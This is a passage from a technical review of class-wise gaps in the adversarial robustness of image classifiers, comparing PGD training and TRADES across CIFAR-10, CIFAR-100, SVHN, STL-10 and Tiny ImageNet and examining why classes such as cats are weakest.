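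The evidence that TRADES widens the best-to-worst gap is much weaker. It rests on the one pair for which Tian and colleagues give results for every class, and a change of 4.9 points between two single training runs could easily be chance. In three of the five pairs, TRADES reduced the distance between the worst class and the average. That distance hardly changed in Tian and colleagues' pair and grew by 2 points in Xu and colleagues' ResNet-18 pair.

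The benefit to the worst class also depends on β. When Xu and colleagues also trained both architectures with β = 1, average robust accuracy was slightly below that of PGD training, at 42.3% for the smaller network and 47.2% for the larger. The worst class was 2 points less robust than under PGD training in the smaller network and 2 points more robust in the larger one.

With β = 6, the smaller network's robustness came with lower accuracy on unmodified images. Its clean accuracy was 80.4%, against 84.5% with PGD training, and its accuracy on the worst class was 60.9%, against 66.2%. TRADES does not always lower clean accuracy on the worst class, since the ResNet-18 in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reached 68.3% with TRADES and 65.4% with PGD training.

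### Other norms, defences and datasets

Xu and colleagues found the same kind of disparity between classes under an l2 limit as under the l-infinity limit. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against l2 perturbations and tested them at radius 0.5 with 20 steps of PGD. They plotted the class errors but did not tabulate them.

They found the same gap between classes with randomized smoothing, a defence that does not train on adversarial examples. A smoothed classifier classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no change to the image within a certain l2 distance can alter it. Error rates were again high for cats and dogs and low for automobiles and ships. Smoothing gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, so the strong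 classes' results are not merely due to PGD failing to find adversarial examples.

The gap is somewhat smaller on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers whose classes are the digits 0 to 9. Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained PreAct ResNet-18 correctly classified 61.2% of attacked 1s but only 26.3% of attacked 8s, a gap of 34.9 points. Tian and colleagues measured a gap of 37.1 points with a ResNet-18.

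Unlike CIFAR-10, SVHN is imbalanced. Its training set has more than twice as many 1s as 8s, which may explain part of the gap. The imbalance cannot explain all of it, because 0s and 9s are slightly rarer than 8s but reached 52.8% and 42.9%.

The advantage of TRADES for the worst class does not carry over to SVHN. In two comparisons by Xu and colleagues and one in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, TRADES with β = 6 raised average robust accuracy by 3 to 4 points, but the worst class changed by −2.9, +0.6 and −0.2 points.

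STL-10 is closer to CIFAR-10, with monkeys in place of frogs, but has only 500 labelled training images per class. On STL-10, Tian and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 had a gap of 51 points. Pethick and colleagues and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* both report an average robust accuracy of 36.9% for a PGD-trained ResNet-18, but Pethick and colleagues report 5.9% for the worst class, while *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports 12.1%. With TRADES, the latter paper reports 38.1% on average and 12.3% for the worst class, so on STL-10 too, the weakest class gained almost nothing.

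## Whether adversarial training widens the gap

The previous section reported gaps for adversarially trained networks under attack. Whether adversarial training widened them depends on the baseline. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, a PGD-trained network has roughly three times the gap of a standard network. Under an attack of radius 8/255, a standard network has no gap because it gets every image wrong. Papers often compare a standard network on unmodified images with an adversarially trained network under attack. In that comparison, the gap grows about fivefold on CIFAR-10 but by less than 50% on CIFAR-100.

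### Accuracy on unmodified images

Xu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and measured the error rate of every class on unmodified test images, in percent:

| | Standard training | PGD training | Increase in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 16.9 | 3.6 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 14.7 | 3.4 |
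| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Airplane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Automobile | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Average | 5.8 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Best-to-worst gap | 9.5 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 3.0 |

Every class lost accuracy, but the four hard classes lost 18.0 points on average and the other six lost 5.4. The hard classes already had the highest error rates after standard training.

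The change is less clear in relative terms. The standard network made 6.3 times as many errors on cats as on automobiles, and the PGD-trained network made 5.7 times as many. This comparison is unreliable because the standard network got only 18 of the 1,000 automobiles wrong. The ratio of cat errors to ship errors rose from 3.2 to 5.4. Across all ten classes, the standard deviation of the error rates rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.57 times the average error rate.

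Benz and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Pethick and colleagues all describe the gap as present after standard training and larger after adversarial training. Xu and colleagues state that the disparity does not exist in standard networks, and describe the errors of their standard network as similar across classes. That claim is too strong, because they measured a gap of 9.5 points in that network, whereas chance would produce a gap of about 2.3 points if all ten classes had the same true error rate of 5.8%.

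The figures for the PGD-trained network are also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues give the error rate on unmodified cats as 34.8% in the table of all ten classes, 33.8% in a comparison of training methods and 32.8% in their text, without explaining the difference. Even the lowest figure leaves a gap of 26.7 points, so the conclusion stands. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain because results vary between training runs. In three PGD runs by Pethick and colleagues, clean accuracy on the worst class averaged 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

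Other networks show the same widening on unmodified images. For Xu and colleagues' WideResNet-28, the gap grew from 8.1 to 21.3 points, and the worst class after PGD training was dogs rather than cats. On SVHN, the gap grew from 3.4 to 13.6 points. For Benz and colleagues' ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the worst class was about 9 points below an average of 92.9% after standard training, and about 30 points below an average of 78.9% after adversarial training.

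### Standard networks under attack

Under an attack of size 8/255, Xu and colleagues' standard networks had roughly zero accuracy on every class, so the 48.4-point gap between classes in their PGD-trained ResNet-18 comes entirely from unequal gains. The PGD-trained network is more accurate under this attack on every class, including cats.

A standard network still classifies some images correctly under a weaker attack, and its accuracy then differs between classes. Pethick and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network at several radii and found that its accuracy varied by class. They interpret this as a property of the dataset, not a consequence of adversarial training, but they also write that adversarial training makes the gap much worse. Both can be true if some classes are harder to defend from the start and adversarial training enlarges the difference.

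Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, studied this unevenness in standard networks without choosing a single radius. They started from the distance *d*(x) between an image and the network's nearest decision boundary, beyond which the answer changes. For each class, they calculated the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that lie further than τ from the boundary:

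$$I_c(\tau)=\frac{\big|\{x\in T_c : f(x)=c,\; d(x)>\tau\}\big|}{|T_c|}$$

This is the class-wise robust accuracy at radius τ. At τ = 0 it equals clean accuracy, and it falls towards zero as τ grows. Two classes can therefore start close together, separate at small radii and meet again at zero. The area under the curve is the average distance to the boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero. Nanda and colleagues compared this area for each class with the area for all other images:

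$$\sigma(c)=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}(I_c)-\mathrm{AUC}(I_{\text{rest}})}{\mathrm{AUC}(I_{\text{rest}})}$$

A value of −0.2 means that images of the class are on average 20% closer to the boundary than the rest.

Nobody can compute *d*(x) directly for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it in three ways. Two attacks, DeepFool and C&W, search for the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the network's prediction, which gives an upper bound. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, but only for a smoothed version of the network.

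They applied these methods to five architectures and five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The images fell into 151 groups. Most were classes, but some were defined by the gender or race of the people in face photographs. The two attacks agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 708 of 755 cases, or 94%. Smoothing agreed with the attacks in at least 75% of cases on CIFAR-10, but in only slightly more than half on CIFAR-100, which is little better than chance. Some groups were weak in every network, while others were weak or strong depending on the network. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the differences depend on both the data and the trained model.

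Classes can therefore differ in robustness without adversarial training. These experiments do not show how much adversarial training adds to the differences, because they include no adversarially trained networks. The FGSM comparison in the 2025 distillation paper includes both standard and adversarially trained networks, but the standard network's accuracy under attack was close to the lowest possible value.

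### The usual comparison

Tian and colleagues compared standard networks on unmodified images with adversarially trained networks under PGD. They measured these best-to-worst gaps, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Standard training, unmodified images | Adversarial training, under attack | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
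| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 4.9 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 1.5 |

The gap was larger after adversarial training on all five datasets and on ImageNet, where it rose from 68 to 78 points. But how many times larger it was mostly reflects how unequal the standard network's class accuracies were. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 had nearly the same gap after adversarial training, yet it was 4.9 times the standard gap on CIFAR-10 and only 1.4 times on STL-10. On MNIST the standard gap is so small that it may be mostly noise, since chance alone would produce a gap of about 1 point at 99% accuracy.

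The CIFAR-100 gaps probably do not cover all 100 classes. Tian and colleagues plotted 12 randomly chosen classes, and a gap of 44 points would be surprisingly small for the full set. Both CIFAR-100 figures are rough, because with 12 classes of 100 test images each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 points at an accuracy of either 25% or 75%.

The increase looks larger when expressed as a ratio of variances. On CIFAR-10, the variance rose from 10.75 to 284.43, a factor of 26, although Tian and colleagues write 28. The standard deviation grew by a factor of 5, similar to the growth in the gap.

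A larger problem is that this comparison changes both the training and the test images. Xu and colleagues' class figures make it possible to add an intermediate step, the PGD-trained network on unmodified images:

| Gap in percentage points | Standard training, unmodified | PGD training, unmodified | PGD training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 9.5 | 28.7 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 8.1 | 21.3 | 47.9 |
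| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | 3.4 | 13.6 | 34.9 |

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the change in training accounts for about half of the total increase in the gap, and the attack accounts for the other half. For the other two networks, the attack accounts for about two thirds. This split depends on the order of the two changes. If the attack comes first, the standard network's gap drops to zero, and the change in training accounts for the entire final gap.

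Researchers still cite these early studies to claim that adversarial training causes large gaps. Shah and colleagues did so in 2026, citing the papers by Benz, Xu and Tian and their colleagues. All 22 models that Shah and colleagues scored were robust, so their results cannot show how standard training compares.

### Could lower average accuracy explain the gap?

PGD training also lowered the average accuracy of Xu and colleagues' network on unmodified images from 94.2% to 83.8%. Perhaps any network with an accuracy of 83.8% would have a wide gap, regardless of the training method. Hard classes may contain more images that a network barely classifies correctly, and anything that weakens the network would then reduce accuracy more on those classes.

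If PGD training had multiplied every class's error rate by 2.8, the factor by which the average error rate rose, the gap on CIFAR-10 would have grown from 9.5 to 26.7 points. The measured gap was 28.7 points, and the 2-point difference is no larger than the discrepancy in Xu and colleagues' figures for cats. For the WideResNet-28, the same calculation gives 21.1 points, and the measured gap was 21.3. On SVHN, it gives 9.0 points, but the measured gap was 13.6, so the errors there became more concentrated in the weak classes.

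The best-to-worst gap slightly overstates how well the proportional explanation fits, because the error rate on automobiles rose by more than the average factor. The difference between the average error rates of the four hard classes and the other six grew from 4.5 to 17.1 points, whereas a proportional increase would have given 12.5. A weaker standard network also need not make proportionally more errors on every class, so the calculation shows only that the objection is plausible.

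Xu and colleagues raise this objection but answer it with theory instead of an experiment. They prove that, in an artificial problem with two bell-shaped classes, the most robust linear classifier does worse than the standard one on the more spread-out class and better on the other. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the classes are equally common and equally spread out, robustness lowers accuracy on both and opens no gap. Neither result establishes what happens with real photographs.

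Better evidence comes from training methods designed to help weak classes. Xu and colleagues tested a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to classes with high error rates. On unmodified images, its average error was close to that of PGD training (16.0% versus 15.5%), but its worst-class error was 22.5% instead of 33.8%. Benz and colleagues also adjusted the class weights after each pass through the training data. This reduced the gap between average and worst-class accuracy in their adversarially trained ResNet-56 from about 30 points to about 10, although average accuracy fell more than in Xu and colleagues' test, from 78.9% to 75%.

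A classifier can therefore average about 80% accuracy with a much smaller gap. But these methods deliberately equalise accuracy across classes, so their results do not show how unequal the classes would be in a standard network with the same average.

To settle the question, researchers would need to train standard networks that are only about 84% accurate on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, for example by stopping training early, using fewer training images or choosing a smaller network. If the gap in these networks were close to 29 points, lower accuracy would be enough to explain the widening on unmodified images. If it stayed near 10, adversarial training would have an effect of its own. The experiment would need more than one way of lowering accuracy, since each might affect some classes more than others, and several networks of each kind to average out the variation between runs.

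The gap under attack needs a different control. One could attack a standard network at a smaller radius, chosen so that its average robust accuracy matches that of the PGD-trained network at 8/255, and then compare the classes. Pethick and colleagues came close to this by plotting a standard network at several radii, but they did not match the averages.

Nobody appears to have published either control. In the nearest experiment, Benz and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-56 on adversarial examples and on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Average accuracy ranged from 93.7% on unmodified images down to 41.6%, but they list only eight averages for nine sets of images, so which average belongs to which set is uncertain. Cats were the weakest class on adversarial examples, but dogs were the weakest under most of the other corruptions, clearly so under frost and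 pixelation. Under Gaussian noise, the network did far better on frogs than on any other class, partly because it labelled many images of other classes as frogs.

A standard network's accuracy can therefore become very uneven across classes when its overall accuracy falls, but the pattern depends on what caused the fall. Benz and colleagues lowered accuracy by changing the test images, so their experiment cannot show how a weaker network's accuracy would vary across classes on the original images.

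Tian and colleagues' STL-10 result is more relevant to that question. STL-10 has a tenth as many labelled training images per class as CIFAR-10, and standard training on it left a gap of 36.1 points on unmodified images. That is wider than the 28.7 points Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 after PGD training. The two datasets draw their photographs from different collections, so the comparison is not matched. Training a standard network on 500 CIFAR-10 images per class would remove that difference.

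## Which classes fail and what they are mistaken for

The gap in robust accuracy between classes varies among adversarially trained networks, but on CIFAR-10 the weakest classes are mostly the same. Cats usually have the lowest robust accuracy, followed by birds, deer and dogs in varying order, and automobiles have the highest. When an attack on an image of a cat succeeds, the network usually labels the cat as another animal.

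### The order of the classes

Tian and colleagues tested four networks, each trained with a different method (PGD training, TRADES, MART or HE), against five attacks. FGSM, PGD and the C&W attack use the network's own gradients. The other two work without access to its parameters. The transfer attack computes perturbations on a separate standard network, and the query-based attack searches for them by observing the network's outputs. In all 20 combinations of network and attack, cats had the lowest robust accuracy and automobiles the highest.

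Some margins were tiny. Under the C&W attack, the TRADES network correctly classified 38.5% of cats and 39.0% of birds, a difference of one image out of the 200 in each class. Birds, deer and dogs had the next three lowest accuracies in 19 of the 20 combinations. In the other, frogs scored 4.8 points below dogs, which could easily be chance with so few images.

The second most robust class was always ship or truck. Airplanes were less clearly ahead of the animals, since horses and frogs were both more robust than them under PGD in the MART and HE networks.

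The second-weakest class varied more:

| Attack | PGD training | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | dog | bird | deer | bird |
| C&W | dog | bird | deer and dog | bird |
| PGD | deer | bird | deer | bird |
| Transfer | dog | dog | dog | bird |
| Query-based | deer | bird | deer | bird |

Birds came second to last in nine of the ten tests of the TRADES and HE networks, but in none of the ten tests of the other two networks. The order among these three classes seems to depend on the network as well as the attack. Tian and colleagues trained only one network with each method, so the difference could come from the method or just from variation between training runs.

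The 20 combinations are weaker evidence than they appear because they involve only four networks, all with the same architecture. But Xu and colleagues, Benz and colleagues, and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* also found that cats were the weakest class under attack in networks with other architectures.

### How similar the class profiles are

Benz and colleagues measured how closely networks agree about the classes. They took each class's deviation from the network's average accuracy, *u_c* = *a_c* − *ā*, and compared the resulting profiles of two networks using cosine similarity:

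$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_c u_c v_c}{\sqrt{\sum_c u_c^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c v_c^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the two profiles have the same shape, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Because each profile averages zero, it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient.

The results of Benz and colleagues imply that they subtracted the average before this calculation, though they do not say so explicitly. They report a cosine similarity of 0.64 for two networks on MNIST, but the cosine similarity of the raw accuracies cannot be below 0.994 if all accuracies are between 90% and 100%, as is normal on MNIST.

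| Networks compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| MNIST, two architectures | 0.64 |
| SVHN, several architectures | about 0.84 on average |
| CIFAR-10, several architectures | above 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, several architectures | above 0.83 |
| ImageNet, several architectures | above 0.88 |
| ImageNet, five adversarially trained networks | above 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, different training settings | above 0.97 |

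The networks in the last row were trained with a smaller penalty on large weights, a different learning rate schedule, or the Adam optimizer instead of the usual stochastic gradient descent. None of these changes affected the profile much. A similarity of 0.93 means that one network's profile accounts for about 86% of the variance in the other's.

The statistic doesn't measure the size of the differences between classes. For Xu and colleagues' standard and PGD-trained networks, tested on unmodified images, the same calculation gives 0.95, although the gap between classes was three times as wide in the PGD-trained network. High similarity also doesn't guarantee the same order of classes, because the classes furthest from the average affect the statistic most.

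All the figures in the table are for accuracy on unmodified images, and most are for standard networks. But applying the formula to Tian and colleagues' robust accuracies under PGD gives a similarity between 0.96 and 0.98 for every pair of their four networks. The similarity between the PGD-trained and TRADES networks is 0.98, even though deer have the second-lowest robust accuracy in one and birds in the other.

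This agreement suggests that the ranking comes mainly from the data. It doesn't show whether cats are hard to classify in general or only in CIFAR-10, because all the networks were trained on the same images and tested on the same 1,000 cat photographs. If those photographs are unusually difficult, every network will do badly on them.

### Which classes the network confuses

A confusion matrix shows which wrong answers a network gives. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of images of class *i* that the network labels as class *j*. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and dividing a diagonal entry by its row total gives that class's robust accuracy when the images are under attack.

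The attacks are usually untargeted, meaning they try to cause any error rather than a particular one. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* argues that the resulting label therefore indicates which other class is easiest to reach. In its confusion matrix for a PGD-trained ResNet-18, most errors are among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs.

Tian and colleagues plotted confusion matrices for six datasets and found that most errors in each were between similar classes. On SVHN, networks confused the digits 6 and 8, and on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 they mostly confused animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles. Attacks on STL-10 almost never made a network label a dog as a truck. The matrices were also all roughly symmetric, so a network that often labelled cats as dogs also often labelled dogs as cats. Benz and colleagues found similar symmetry for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10.

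Tian and colleagues give the full row of the confusion matrix for cats. They attacked a TRADES network on all 1,000 test cats, using a variant of PGD that sharpens the network's class probabilities before computing the gradient. Robust accuracy on cats was 26.2% under this attack, compared with 29.4% under ordinary PGD.

| Network's answer | Unmodified cats | Attacked cats |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
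| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Automobile | 4 | 16 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |

The network labelled almost as many attacked cats "dog" as "cat". It labelled 87% of the 738 misclassified cats as other animals, compared with 56% if the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Without an attack, it misclassified only 290 cats, but the share labelled as other animals was almost the same, at 86%.

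The symmetry can only be approximate. In an exactly symmetric matrix, each class would gain as many wrongly labelled images as it lost, so robust classes would rarely appear as wrong answers. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) counted how often six networks wrongly predicted each class on CIFAR-10. "Cat" was a common wrong answer, as symmetry would suggest, but so was "airplane", one of the more robust classes.

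### Removing dogs or protecting them less

Confusion matrices show that the network often confuses cats and dogs, but not whether dogs are the reason for its low robust accuracy on cats. Tian and colleagues tested this by changing how they trained the network.

In one experiment, an attack made a network classify 200 of the 1,000 test cats as dogs. A new network was then trained with all dogs removed from the training set. When the same images were attacked again, 119 of the 200 cats were robust, and the other 81 were mistaken for another class.

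For 60% of these cat images, removing one wrong answer did not expose another. The researchers had expected that it might, since an image can be close to several classes at once. They saw the same effect for other pairs, including automobile and truck, and airplane and ship.

The figure of 119 probably overstates the effect of dogs somewhat. Two networks trained on identical data fail on different images, so some of the 200 cats would have become robust even if the dogs had stayed. Tian and colleagues don't report a comparison between two such networks. Removing any class also makes the task easier, because the network has nine possible answers instead of ten.

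Tian and colleagues' second experiment kept all ten classes. TRADES normally uses the same penalty weight β for every image, but they gave each class its own β, leaving nine at 6 and reducing the value for dogs to 0.5. This weakened the penalty for unstable predictions on dog images.

| Robust accuracy | β = 6 for dogs | β = 0.5 for dogs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 26.2% | 33.6% | +7.4 |
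| Dog | 43.0% | 34.1% | −8.9 |

Cats became more robust although nothing about their training had changed. The simplest explanation is that the boundary between the two classes moved towards the dogs and away from the cats. The two classes ended up with almost equal robust accuracy, with a small net loss. Variation between training runs could account for some of the 7.4-point gain, but the gain is large compared with the standard deviation of 2.5 points that Pethick and colleagues measured for the worst class under PGD training.

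### Changing the background

Tian and colleagues also suspected that the network relies on the background. To test this, they took the handwritten digits of MNIST, which normally all have the same plain background, and coloured the backgrounds so that some digits shared a colour, such as 2 and 3, while others did not, such as 2 and 5. A network adversarially trained on these images confused digits that had the same background when it was attacked. Without an attack, the background had much less influence.

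This experiment used a perturbation radius of 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. At that radius, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier could withstand every permitted change. The experiment shows that shared backgrounds can determine which classes a network confuses, but it doesn't show how much they matter at ordinary radii.

Tian and colleagues ran a more realistic test on CIFAR-10. They sorted the cat images in the test set by the network's confidence in "cat" under attack and noticed that the most robust ones had white backgrounds. They then replaced the background of all 1,000 cat images with white, without retraining the network. Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%.

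The number of attacked cats that the network labelled as dogs fell from 254 to 136, and the numbers labelled as deer, frogs, horses and birds fell by less. But the number labelled as airplanes rose from 34 to 76, and the number labelled as trucks rose from 33 to 50. Vehicles' share of the errors rose from 13% to 26%. A plain background may make an image look more like an airplane against the sky, which would also fit Medi and colleagues' finding that "airplane" is a common wrong answer. Combining white backgrounds with the lower β for dogs raised robust accuracy on cats to 43.5%.

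These results show that the background affects whether an attack on a cat image succeeds, but not that backgrounds are why cats rank last. Tian and colleagues changed only the cat images, and white backgrounds might have helped deer and birds just as much. Part of the gain could also come from a limit on the attack. A white pixel already has the highest possible colour values, so the attack can only darken it, but it can lighten or darken most other pixels.

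### Distance between classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, tested the effect of similar classes more directly by changing which classes a network had to distinguish. They trained two TRADES networks on five CIFAR-10 classes each, one on cat, bird, deer, dog and horse, and the other on cat, airplane, automobile, ship and truck. The cat images were the same in both, but cats were the least robust class among the animals and the most robust among the vehicles.

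A class can therefore go from the lowest robust accuracy to the highest without any change to its own images. Cats are hard to classify in CIFAR-10 because the dataset also contains five other kinds of animal. Any animal might do well if the other four classes were all vehicles, so the experiment doesn't explain why cats do worse than horses or frogs.

Lee and colleagues also trained two-class networks, pairing birds with deer, horses or trucks. These three classes are progressively further from birds in a TRADES network's internal representation. They had nearly the same accuracy when paired with each other, so differences in their difficulty should not affect the result much. As the distance from birds increased, accuracy on birds rose and the accuracy gap between birds and the other class shrank. This was true both for standard networks on unmodified images and for TRADES networks under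 PGD.

For all ten classes, they calculated an average distance. The network's second-to-last layer turns each image *x* into a list of numbers *g*(*x*), called features. If μ_c is the average of these lists over the images of class *c*, the average distance from class *c* to the other classes is

$$\bar d_c=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\lVert \mu_c-\mu_k\rVert_2$$

Classes with a smaller average distance tended to have lower robust accuracy, but the spread of the images within a class showed no clear relationship with it. This is evidence against explaining the ranking by spread alone, which is the explanation in Xu and colleagues' artificial problem.

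The correlation with distance is partly circular, because Lee and colleagues measured the distances in an adversarially trained network, and a network that cannot separate cats from dogs will give them similar features. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* avoids this problem by using a ResNet-18 with standard training. A two-dimensional map of that network's features also placed cats closer to dogs, birds and deer than to automobiles and trucks, although such maps can distort the distances between groups.

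The training method introduced in *DAFA* provides further evidence. It shifts training weight from some classes to others, and shifts the most between classes that the network confuses. To help cats, for instance, it takes more weight from dogs than from trucks. Over three training runs, this raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5%, while the average fell only from 49.8% to 49.1%. A method by Xu and colleagues that adjusts classes according to their accuracy, without considering which ones are similar, reached 25.8% for the worst class and 44.7% on average. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result agrees with Tian and colleagues' experiment on dogs.

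A class can be robust even if it closely resembles another. Networks often confuse automobiles and trucks, yet automobiles are the most robust class. Average distance from the other classes may explain this, because automobiles closely resemble only trucks and are far from the six animal classes, while cats resemble several classes.

Similarity between classes can even help. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied features that contribute to the scores of more than one class. Wheels, for example, distinguish automobiles and trucks from the other eight classes but not from each other. For each class, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked images. They then compared these contributions between classes using cosine similarity and added up the positive values.

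With ten classes, this total can be at most 90. In a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, it peaked at 25.6, when robust accuracy was also at its highest, 47.8%. By the end of training, the total had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%. The loss of shared features may not have caused the drop in robust accuracy, because the network was also memorising its training images during this period.

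## Gaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On datasets with 100 or more classes, an adversarially trained network usually has at least one class with robust accuracy at or near zero. On CIFAR-10, by comparison, the worst class's robust accuracy is about half the average.

### The worst classes on CIFAR-100

Pethick and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at radius 8/255. Its average robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 28.2%. The worst 20 classes averaged 6.5%, and the worst class scored 0%.

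Two other sources give similar results. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested PreAct ResNet-18 networks with AutoAttack. *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn's student study from Brown University, tested smaller ResNet-9 networks with 20 steps of PGD. Each cell below gives the average accuracy, then the worst-class accuracy, in percent.

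| Source | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pethick and colleagues | PGD | 56.3 / 6 | 28.2 / 0 |
| Jin and colleagues | PGD | 54.6 / 19 | 22.8 / 1 |
| Jin and colleagues | TRADES | 54.6 / 19 | 23.6 / 1 |
| Ahn | PGD | 49.6 / 1 | 22.3 / 0 |
| Ahn | TRADES | 47.7 / 11 | 19.6 / 0 |

Some of these classes have low accuracy even without an attack. A class with 6% clean accuracy can have at most 6% robust accuracy, though the lowest clean and robust scores may belong to different classes. Ahn's ResNet-9 with standard training correctly classified at least 39% of the unmodified images in every class, but PGD training lowered this minimum to 1%. On CIFAR-10, the worst class's clean accuracy averaged 57.5% in the three PGD runs by Pethick and colleagues.

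### What 0 out of 100 means

Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so a robust accuracy of 0% means the attack succeeded on all 100. The result is exact for those images, because a stronger attack could not lower it.

The result is less certain for other images of the same class. A class with a true robust accuracy of 3% would score 0 out of 100 about 5% of the time, so 3% is a reasonable upper limit for a class chosen in advance. The worst class was instead selected for having the lowest of 100 scores, and allowing for this raises the limit to about 7%.

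Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the zero. If each of the worst 20 classes had a true accuracy of 6.5%, their measured average, at least one of them would score zero in only about one of every 40 tests. So at least one class probably has a true accuracy below 6.5%.

An accuracy of zero on a class also applies only to the trained network that was tested. When Pethick and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best worst-class accuracy on held-out images, accuracy on the worst class was 2% under attack and 15% without one.

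### Which CIFAR-100 classes are weakest

Ahn trained eight networks with different variants of adversarial training and ranked the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 by their average robust accuracy. Small mammals had the lowest, just below people. The next five from the bottom were large carnivores, reptiles, aquatic mammals, large omnivores and herbivores, and non-insect invertebrates. All seven averaged below 13%, while the other 13 superclasses averaged above 19%. Large natural outdoor scenes, such as seas and mountains, had the highest robust accuracy.

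The same seven superclasses ranked lowest in seven of the eight networks. In the eighth, medium-sized mammals replaced non-insect invertebrates. Each superclass has 500 test images, so these averages are much steadier than the scores of single classes. They resemble the CIFAR-10 results, where animals are mostly less robust than vehicles.

Similarity between classes probably contributes here too. The "people" superclass consists of babies, boys, girls, men and women, which are hard to tell apart in 32 × 32 pixel images. Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-56 often confused these five classes with each other but almost never with reptiles.

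A class can be much less robust than the average for its superclass. Foxes belong to the medium-sized mammals, whose robust accuracy averaged above 19%, but Ahn's PGD and TRADES networks correctly classified fewer than 5% of attacked fox images.

### Ahn's results at different training radii

Ahn also trained networks at seven radii from 1/255 to 16/255 and tested them all at 8/255. Average clean accuracy fell steadily as the training radius grew. Average robust accuracy rose up to a training radius of 8/255, then levelled off with PGD training and declined with TRADES.

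The standard deviation of both clean and robust accuracy across classes rose with the training radius. The rise for robust accuracy is partly a floor effect, because networks trained at small radii had low robust accuracy at 8/255. Average clean accuracy was well above zero at every radius, so a floor effect does not explain the rise for clean accuracy.

After adversarial training, clean accuracy on chairs stayed close to that of the standard network, even at a training radius of 16/255. Clean accuracy on foxes fell below 20% with PGD training at large radii, and robust accuracy on foxes was below 5% at every training radius.

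Ahn partly attributes the failure on foxes to overfitting. The network trained at 1/255 eventually withstood attacks on more than 80% of the fox images in the training set, but on none in the test set. This comparison may exaggerate the overfitting, because the test figure is for a radius of 8/255, while the training figure may have been measured with the training attack, at 1/255.

The study reports only one network for each setting, and chairs and foxes are extreme examples. Its results for superclasses and for the overall standard deviation are more reliable than the curves for individual classes.

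### Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Pethick and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 had an average robust accuracy of 23.5% on it, with 4.5% for the worst 40 classes and 0% for the worst class. Its clean accuracy was 47.8% on average and 2% for the worst class.

More training data seems to help the worst class on unmodified images but not under attack. Jin and colleagues tested a published WideResNet-28-10 trained with 50 million artificially generated images. Its clean accuracy was 65.2% on average and 26% on its worst class. Under AutoAttack, the average was 31.3%, but the worst class still scored 0%. The two networks also differ in size and in the attack used to test them, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

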